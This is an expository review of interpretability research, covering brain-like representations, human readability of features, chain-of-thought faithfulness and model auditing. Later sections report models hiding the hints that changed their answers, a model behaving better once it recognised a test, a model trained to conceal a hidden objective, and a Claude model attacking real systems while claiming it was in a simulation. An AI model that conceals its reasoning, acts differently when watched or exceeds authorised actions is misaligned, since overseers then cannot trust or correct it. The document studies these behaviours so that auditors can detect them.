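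Their criticism of the fit to brain recordings applies more widely. In studies of navigation in mice, vision in macaques and hearing in people, networks whose activity varied in more independent directions predicted brain activity better. More directions give a linear prediction more variables to fit with, so a high score may partly reflect the number of directions rather than a shared mechanism.

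Dorrell and Whittington agree that the inhibitory ring is unrealistic but argue that path integration still matters. Without it, the ring produces two groups of hexagonal grids rotated 30 degrees from each other, a pattern researchers don't see in animals. Adding path integration aligns the grids. A later network by Schaeffer and others developed several aligned modules when training also rewarded it for keeping different positions distinct and preserving short distances. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks reliably learn grid cells if they have to track position, represent it precisely and obey biological limits such as low activity. The exact conditions are still uncertain.

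*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reduces the designers' influence on the output. Its network learned to predict its next sensory input from its movements and distorted earlier inputs, and developed both grid and place cells. But the researchers also required each unit to be either excitatory or inhibitory, like most real neurons, and place cells dominated under some settings. The result supports convergence under realistic constraints, but it doesn't show that the task alone is enough to produce it.

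A network with convincing grid cells may not use them to navigate. In the brain, cells that respond to both position and direction appear to shift activity from one grid cell to the next as the animal moves. Dorrell and Whittington report that standard recurrent networks instead track movement along two separate directions, using units that fire in parallel bands. The networks build their grid cells from these bands and can track position without the grid cells.

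## Experiments on whether people can read human-like models more easily

A neuroscientist who finds grid cells in a trained network will recognise them at once but may still misjudge what the network does with them. Researchers therefore have to test the people who inspect a network to learn whether human-like representations make it easier to understand. Most of these experiments have used vision models, because anyone can look at a set of pictures and guess what they have in common.

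### An early test with single units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine vision models with 6.8 million to 89 million weights. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated one unit of a network and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

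When the examples were natural photographs, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Units were no easier to read in larger models or in models trained on more data, and no model did better than GoogLeNet, a design from almost a decade earlier. Models with more human-like decisions were no easier to read either. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected scale to help, partly because models trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

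Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. If the images that activate a unit least all show corn, a participant can reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the unit detects. To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones. Participants should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the model ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had scored slightly higher in the original study, but ViT-B/32's score was further above its baseline. The earlier comparison between models is therefore less reliable than you might expect from its huge sample.

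### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no wrong option to rule out. They tested six vision transformers, which treat patches of a picture as tokens. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models, which learned from pictures with human labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. All the models were of similar size except ViT-S, which was smaller.

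The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break each model's last layer of activations into features. For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features that contributed most to classifying it. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it was active, and a computer-generated image that also activated it. In the first task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the second, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

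Some features are active in a small spot and others across half the picture, so a random click is more likely to hit some than others. The scoring corrects for this. A click on a spot with above-average activation scores

50 + 50 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

where p is the share of the picture that is less active than the clicked spot, and m is the share that is less active than the picture's average. If m is 0.70 and p is 0.94, the score is 90. Clicks on spots with below-average activation score between 0 and 50.

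A separate image-and-text model scored how well the descriptions matched the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active, and chance on this score was 0.19. A second score measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Learned from | Clicks | Match to images | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
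| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B was easier to read than all four foundation models on all three measures, but the size of its lead is less certain. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from about 6 points to 1.4. The choice of features may also have favoured the supervised models. The researchers picked features that help sort photographs into named categories, and models that learn from human labels probably organise more of their features around such categories.

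### Which kinds of likeness went with readability

Colin and colleagues then checked which properties of the six models correlated with higher scores. They measured agreement with people at two levels. Broad agreement concerns differences between categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Fine agreement concerns differences within a category, such as how alike two species of butterfly look. The table shows correlations with the click scores, and has two figures where the researchers used two datasets.

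| Property of the model | Correlation with click score |
|---|---|
| Features active in small, focused areas | 0.91 |
| Agreement with people on broad categories | 0.84 and 0.71 |
| Agreement with people on fine visual detail | −0.41 and 0.20 |
| Reliance on the same parts of a picture as people | 0.14 |
| Accuracy at naming objects | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at labelling each region of a picture | −0.54 |

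The description scores showed a similar pattern. Focused features probably help because the reader has something definite to look at. A feature active on dogs' ears is easier to identify than one active across most of a street scene. DINOv3, whose training encourages focused features, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 on clicks. That fits the explanation, although the two models also differ in other ways, including patch size.

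Each correlation is based on only six points, one per model, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.84 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.98. Broad agreement and readability probably go together, but six models are too few to measure precisely how closely. The correlation of 0.71 on the second dataset was not significant. The main analysis included 27 correlations, of which one or two would pass the usual threshold by chance. Six passed, all for focused features or for broad agreement on the first dataset.

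The negative findings are just as uncertain. Colin and colleagues conclude that readability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to rule out a relationship. The correlation between models' accuracy at labelling regions and how well people's descriptions matched was −0.77, just short of significance, so more capable models could well be harder to read.

A correlation also can't show whether making a model more human-like would make it easier to read. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that focused features and broad agreement may occur together. Labelled training data could produce both. If people find a model readable only because its features are focused, teaching another model human categories would not make that model easier to read.

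### Confidence without accuracy

People were most confident about DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68, but it came last on clicks and on agreement between people, and second to last on the match to images. In this measurable form of false familiarity, participants were often sure of descriptions that others didn't share, which suggests that many of those descriptions were wrong.

Every model's average confidence fell between 3.38 and 3.68, so DINOv2 didn't seem much clearer than the rest. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers had treated its features as a reference for interpretable representations. Confidence barely changed when accuracy did, and the correlation between the two was only about 0.3 for both description scores. An auditor therefore can't use how confident they feel to judge which model they understand. The click task is a better check because it makes the reader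 predict something about a new picture.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Another way to close the gap is to teach people the machine's concepts. Chess suits this approach because programs play far better than people and human players already have a rich vocabulary for the game. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its activations.

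The overlap can shrink in a network's deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. An auditor who knew only the human concepts would understand less of the layers closest to the network's choice of move.

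Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that players don't already have. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line it chose with worse lines it rejected. They looked for a direction v in the activations that satisfies

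v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same step of the chosen and rejected lines. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. Many directions can satisfy this condition, so the method picks the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which leaves most of its components at zero. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

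The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept and checked whether it chose better moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

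Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then attempted new ones. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

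In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, which provoked black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened black's king enough for white to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterward.

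The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues ran that comparison only with networks, which learned faster from a concept's own examples than from random positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect surprising moves, though Schut and colleagues argue that players at this level already look for them. General exposure to strong play may also have helped them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a study on teaching basic chess tactics, shows how to include such controls. One group receives no explanations and another receives placebo ones.

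Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters' improvement was in predicting AlphaZero. That would be useful to an overseer, but it doesn't mean the grandmasters learned how AlphaZero finds its moves. They never received a name or description for any concept, and the researchers found it hard to say what two puzzles for the same concept had in common.

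### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for such concepts. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", so named because its activity roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name encourages readers to assume that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new name would remind them that the two only overlap. Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that larger models will share all our concepts, because a system that surpasses people is likely to use some that people lack.

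The researchers tested the idea by adding a word to Gemma's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model fixed. To capture what Gemma treats as a good answer, they had it score its own answers, then trained the word on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as extremely "good" in this new sense, compared with 3.2 for those requested as extremely "not good". One request for a "not good" tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, and refusals were often among the answers that Gemma scored lowest. A person could learn something about the model's standards from such examples.

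In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a later version of Gemma to explain its new words. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery or short answers, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92 per cent of the way to the target on average, and the model's longer explanations moved it 83 per cent of the way. Ordinary language can therefore reproduce much of these words' effect.

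Some explanations worked for the model but would mislead a person. For a new word that meant single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the replies of Gemini, another Google model. The two models shared an association that people don't have. Neither paper tested whether people who learned the new words understood a model better.

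### The missing experiment

None of these studies made a model more human-like and measured whether auditors then did better. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) came closest, with 480 human learners and simple machine teachers. Teacher and learner each had a grid of the same items, but the items could be arranged differently. The teacher revealed the label of one item from each class, and the learner had to label the rest. An item in the middle of its class on the teacher's grid could be a misleading example on the learner's grid.

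Learners generally did better when the two grids were more alike. A teacher that mislabelled 40 per cent of items but had a similar grid (0.8 on the researchers' scale) was about as useful as one that made no errors but had a less similar grid (0.3). The effect was less clear when each class filled a column, perhaps because people didn't expect that arrangement. This is evidence that similarity can improve communication, but learning labels from a cooperative teacher is much easier than finding a fault in a large network.

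Researchers already have suitable models for a more direct test. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes two versions of one vision model, only one of which matches human similarity judgements well. Running Colin and colleagues' tasks on both versions would show whether the closer match makes features easier to read. To test auditing, researchers could plant the same fault in each version, such as a habit of calling any animal on snow a wolf, and give each version to a separate group of auditors with the same tools and time. The researchers would need to record false alarms and confidence as well as whether auditors found the fault, because a more human-like model could make auditors more confident without helping them find it.

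## When human labels mislead the people who inspect models

Auditors' confidence is weak evidence that they understand a model, so they need other ways to detect false familiarity. It can arise when researchers decide what to look for, label what they find, read a model's written reasoning, or assume that a model with one human-like part also has the rest of a human mind.

### Looking only for human concepts

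Most methods for finding representations start from a concept that people already have. To train a probe for sarcasm, for example, someone first has to label sentences as sarcastic or sincere. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that this biases what the whole field finds. Even with sparse autoencoders, researchers usually judge features by whether they can label them clearly. Researchers may therefore have found many human concepts in networks partly because they were looking for them.

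Pierucci and colleagues use the term xeno-representation for a distinction that a model uses but for which people have no adequate concept. A chess strategy nobody has thought of yet would not qualify, because people could understand it once someone explained it. In one illustration, they ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. People have no concept for this, but a network that represents both has a point midway between the two patterns of activations, which matters only if the model uses it.

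They support the possibility with a counting argument. A property, in their sense, is any set of internal states, such as all the states in which a model represents Paris. A description is a finite string of symbols. Anyone could arrange all finite strings in a numbered list, so there are no more describable properties than whole numbers. If a network has infinitely many possible states, a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor gives

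describable properties ≤ whole numbers < sets of states

and some properties must have no description at all.

Real networks have a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. With N states there are 2ᴺ properties, and a long enough list could describe any of them. But even a toy network of 40 neurons, each either on or off, has about a trillion states, so describing an arbitrary property could take a trillion yes-or-no entries. For real networks, the argument therefore shows only that most properties have no short description.

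The argument is valid, but we can learn almost nothing about trained models from it because it applies equally to a mercury thermometer. If the height of the mercury can vary continuously, the thermometer has infinitely many states and more sets of states than there are descriptions, yet nobody would conclude that it uses concepts beyond human understanding. Nearly all of these sets are arbitrary, and nothing the thermometer does depends on them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most sets of states aren't representations, and that only experiments can show whether trained models use representations that people can't describe. Their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. They expect models trained on human text to share many human categories, but see no reason why every useful intermediate step should match one.

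Pierucci and colleagues' distinction between locating a representation and interpreting it is more useful. Researchers can find a pattern that recurs in many contexts, change it and measure a consistent effect before anyone knows what the pattern means. For example, an auditor could monitor an unnamed direction that reliably becomes active before a model deletes files. Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing the effect with that of changing random directions, and testing it on data that wasn't used to find the pattern.

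A candidate xeno-representation must also resist attempts to label it. Such resistance is weak evidence, because researchers may not have tried the right label. Linear probes for black and white discs failed on Othello-GPT, but probes for "mine" and "yours", an easy distinction to understand, worked. Finding the same unlabelled pattern in several models wouldn't settle the question either, since the models could have converged on something people lack or something people have yet to recognise.

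### Labels that fit the examples

A label can fit every example a researcher has seen and still be wrong about what a feature does. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event, while those from a collection of novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

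To measure how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether a set contained the sentences with the highest activations or a random selection.

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
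| At random | 29 | 14% |

Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns as often as real neurons did, so a pattern among the ten sentences that activate a neuron most is poor evidence that the neuron represents anything. Because BERT places similar sentences close together, the sentences furthest along any direction tend to share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so that topic differs between collections. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

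Some patterns held up better. For example, as the activation of neuron 275 rose, the word "quick" became steadily rarer in the Quora questions. An auditor can therefore learn more by testing a label on several collections of text, and on weak activations as well as the strongest.

A more severe test is to remove everything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a label, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in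 a control that gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively poorly, so the test is more informative for those models.

A network with random weights can produce readable features because it still responds consistently to each token, and an autoencoder can pick out that response. Such a feature reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned, and an automatic label can make it sound more sophisticated than it is. One label for a feature in a randomised network described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In all three examples listed for that feature, the active token was "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The much simpler label "the token 'Stark'" fits just as well. To choose between the labels, an auditor needs passages for which they predict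 different activations, such as one about Stark County and one about a king.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did distinguish the networks. They calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on one token. A feature that responds only to "Stark" scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3 if the logarithms are to base 2. This measure, called entropy, rose in the later layers of trained models but generally stayed lower in random ones. The noise control also had high entropy, so a wide spread doesn't by itself indicate an abstract concept. But the trained model had features that combined a wide spread with an accurate label, which is what one would expect of a learned concept.

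Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the autoencoder but left the language model intact. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. Labels for these features predicted when they would be active with an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. A high label score therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The result doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because some learning is still possible within 37 degrees.

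Researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones an autoencoder would recover. One common design reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but found only three of the features. Another design found nearly all of them, but only 43 per cent when some features were much rarer than others, as in real text.

Experiments that edit a model's features need controls too. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether such edits could make a model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city, such as its language. Normal autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on this kind of test. The restricted version matched them, and one with fully random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62. An autoencoder has tens of thousands of features to edit, so some combination may work even if none of them is a unit the model uses.

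An intervention is stronger evidence for a label when the label implies a specific result that would otherwise be unlikely. When researchers replaced Claude's feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", their labels implied that the year Claude predicted should end in 8, and it did. A random change might well disrupt the prediction but would seldom produce an 8.

### Treating written reasoning as a record

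Researchers have to test whether a reasoning model's chain of thought is accurate before auditors can rely on it instead of inspecting the model's internals. Claude's false claim that it had "carried the 1" is not enough evidence to judge chains of thought, because Claude made it after answering. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret models. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27. The paper calls a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, affect the answer, and include everything relevant that affected it. In one unfaithful example, a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. Someone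 who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so part of the calculation must have happened outside them.

A common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint and found that, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. A language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

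| What the hint said | Share of cases in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

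These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second automatic judging procedure gave 82.6 per cent overall, and 98.9 rather than 68.3 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. Young did not check either procedure against human judgements. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. The results are good evidence that models sometimes leave out what changed their answer, but they don't establish how often this happens in ordinary use.

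An auditor is also more likely to find the hint mentioned in a model's reasoning than in its final answer. In a rougher keyword count, 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of a network's computation. They found that many of the flagged chains of thought, more than half in some models, counted as faithful on other tests. This is a fair objection to calling the written steps false, but if the text omits the reason the answer changed, it will still mislead an auditor who wants to know why the model gave that answer.

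*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints, on standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently for each. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not completely. An auditor also cannot assume that a correct answer came from faithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, though models tended to be less certain of their less faithful answers.

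Even when the text does influence the answer, readers may not be able to tell which parts matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step as

importance = P(same final answer, given the text up to and including the step) − P(same final answer, given only the text before it)

The study estimated these probabilities by having a model finish its answer 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first check made no difference, while the second raised the probability of its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. The study used small models and mostly mathematical problems, and it did not test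 human readers.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the text two large models wrote with their activations. On easy questions that mainly required recall, a probe could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could, while the models kept writing as if they were still deciding. On difficult science questions, more of the reasoning was genuine. The models also changed course in the text almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in its expected answer, so these changes are usually more than imitations of a person thinking aloud.

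The difference between easy and hard questions supports the case for monitoring written reasoning. If a task is too hard to complete without writing down intermediate steps, the model has to put some of its reasoning where a monitor can read it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this kind of monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarizes their argument that current models reason in natural language, so monitors can check that text for an intention to misbehave. The opportunity is fragile because new training methods could make the text less readable, and new designs could let models reason in activations instead of words.

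A monitor can be useful even when a model's written reasoning leaves out much of the computation behind its plan. If the model writes that it will disable a test, that is a good reason to investigate. Not finding such a sentence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially on tasks the model can do without writing anything down.

Auditors can also test written reasons by using them to predict the model's decisions in new cases, an approach that *Position* (2026) describes. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's income is too low. If the auditor raises the income and the model still rejects the application, income was probably not decisive. If changing only the applicant's name reverses the decision, the written reasoning left something out.

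### Filling in the rest of a mind

Even a correct label can mislead people who assume that the model is human-like in other ways too. The chess network sometimes found a winning sacrifice but then played another move, and Llama had an orderly scale for durations but compared them no better than chance. Someone who saw only these human-like parts would naturally, but wrongly, expect the chess network to play the sacrifice and Llama to compare durations well.

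The risk is greater with words such as "believes" and "wants", because applying either to a person implies many other things about them. Pierucci and colleagues describe incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't.

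When investigators made it clearer to the model that its targets were real, its attacks did not reliably stop. The model had written "this is a simulation", which read like a report that it believed the targets weren't real. But a person who attacked because of that belief should stop once convinced otherwise. Anthropic revised its earlier interpretation and warned against inferring what Claude believed from its chain of thought alone.

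Similar doubts apply to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a person, noticing a test, saying so and behaving differently because of it tend to go together. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which these were partly separate in models. Researchers could sometimes distinguish tests from real use by examining a model's activations when its output said little about the difference. An auditor who finds this distinction in the activations therefore still has to test whether it changes what the model does.

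A model's choices may be consistent enough for a formula to rank the outcomes it favours, but that doesn't show that the model represents its own interests or would protect them. To find out whether a model "wants" to avoid shutdown, an auditor could check whether it tries another method when the first one fails, gives up something else to avoid shutdown, and still avoids it when the instructions no longer mention it. A person with that desire would probably do all three, but a model might do only one.

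## What audits of real models gain from human-readable representations

A model's written reasoning can leave out important information, so an auditor might train a second system to read the model's activations and report what the model knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) why such reports could pass every check people make and still be wrong.

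### Translating a model's knowledge or predicting a person's belief

Their main example is a vault with a diamond in it. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show, so it has to keep track of what happens in the room. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the video looks normal, but the network may represent the theft. The owner therefore wants a reporter, a system that reads the network's activations and answers the question "Is the diamond still there?"

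People train the reporter on scenes where they are sure of the answer. It could become a direct translator, which bases its answer on what the network represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what someone watching the video would believe. The two give the same answer whenever

what the network represents = what a person concludes from the video

and this holds for every scene that people label correctly, provided the network is also right. Both reporters would get a perfect score on such scenes, in training and in later tests. They disagree when the video fools people, but people's labels are then wrong too, so a test based on those labels would mark the translator down.

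If training favours the simpler reporter, it matters how closely the network's concepts resemble ours. If the network has a feature for "the diamond is in the vault", translation is easy because the reporter only has to copy that feature. If the network tracks the room with quantities that have no human names, the reporter has to work out from them whether the diamond is there, and imitating a person may be simpler. Human-like concepts should therefore help, but a language model trained on human writing also represents what people tend to believe, which makes imitation easier too.

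Auditors can find a readable feature and still mistake what it represents. A feature for "the diamond is there" and one for "a person would think the diamond is there" are both easy to understand, and both would be active in the same ordinary scenes. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which they know the truth and the auditors don't.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) created such a case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, an automatic grader that stands in for human judges. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. The model also acted on the other five without being trained to,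 which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Four teams looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, the researchers later compared eight auditing techniques, this time knowing the objective. Analysing the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features worked best. Keyword searches worked only if the auditor already knew what to look for. Getting the model to play another character, which had the same knowledge but was less inclined to hide it, was also promising and needed no access to activations.

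The contest shows the value of access, but not how much the readable features contributed, because the successful teams could also search documents that described the objective. Those documents also made the objective unusually easy to name. If a model learned an aim from many scattered examples, there might be no document that describes it.

### Features for suspecting a test

Developers also use readable directions when they test new models, and report some of the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, attribute this to the model's greater ability to recognise tests. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the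 model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

Without a readable direction for "this is a test", Anthropic might have mistaken the 0 per cent for an improvement in the model's values. The 8 per cent is less certain, because it estimates how the model would behave without suspicion only if the subtraction removed the suspicion and little else, and the researchers had only partly corrected the problem.

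Researchers can make a direction like this for any concept they can describe. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) did so for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as pursuing a goal sincerely and gaming the reward. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, for about $500 in total. The direction for a pair is the average activation for one side minus the average for the other. Every direction picked out at least one real chat or web text that expressed its concept, and pushing activations along the directions changed what the models wrote.

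These checks don't show how many cases the directions miss. The researchers also found the fewest real examples for specialised coding concepts and for attacks on safety measures, which are among the things an auditor most needs to detect.

The study also shows that substantially different directions can pass the same labelled test, so a good score may reveal little about what a detector measures. With only eight stories for each side, the directions sorted new stories well. But two directions for the same pair, made from different stories, had a similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means identical. With about 500 stories for each side, the similarity rose to 0.99. Even a stable direction, however, can track what looks deceptive to people rather than what the model represents as deceptive.

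### Turning activations into words

All these directions depend on someone thinking of the right concept beforehand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove that requirement. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both parts for an accurate result, which the researchers score as

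share recovered = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This improves on the diamond reporter, because matching people's expectations doesn't raise a description's score unless the description also helps rebuild the activations. But the score doesn't reward human concepts either. In some early experiments, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising.

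To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The descriptions are therefore readable partly because the verbaliser began by imitating these guesses. The researchers acknowledge that this training introduces unknown biases. The descriptions don't seem to contain a hidden code, though, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

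The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable, as were statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could check only statements about the text the model had read, so they have no comparable error rate for statements about what the model was thinking.

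Another way to test a description is to edit it. The researchers repeated the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6 and found "rabbit" in the description at the line break. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes such as "habit" to "house", then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between them to the model's own activations changed the rhyme about half the time.

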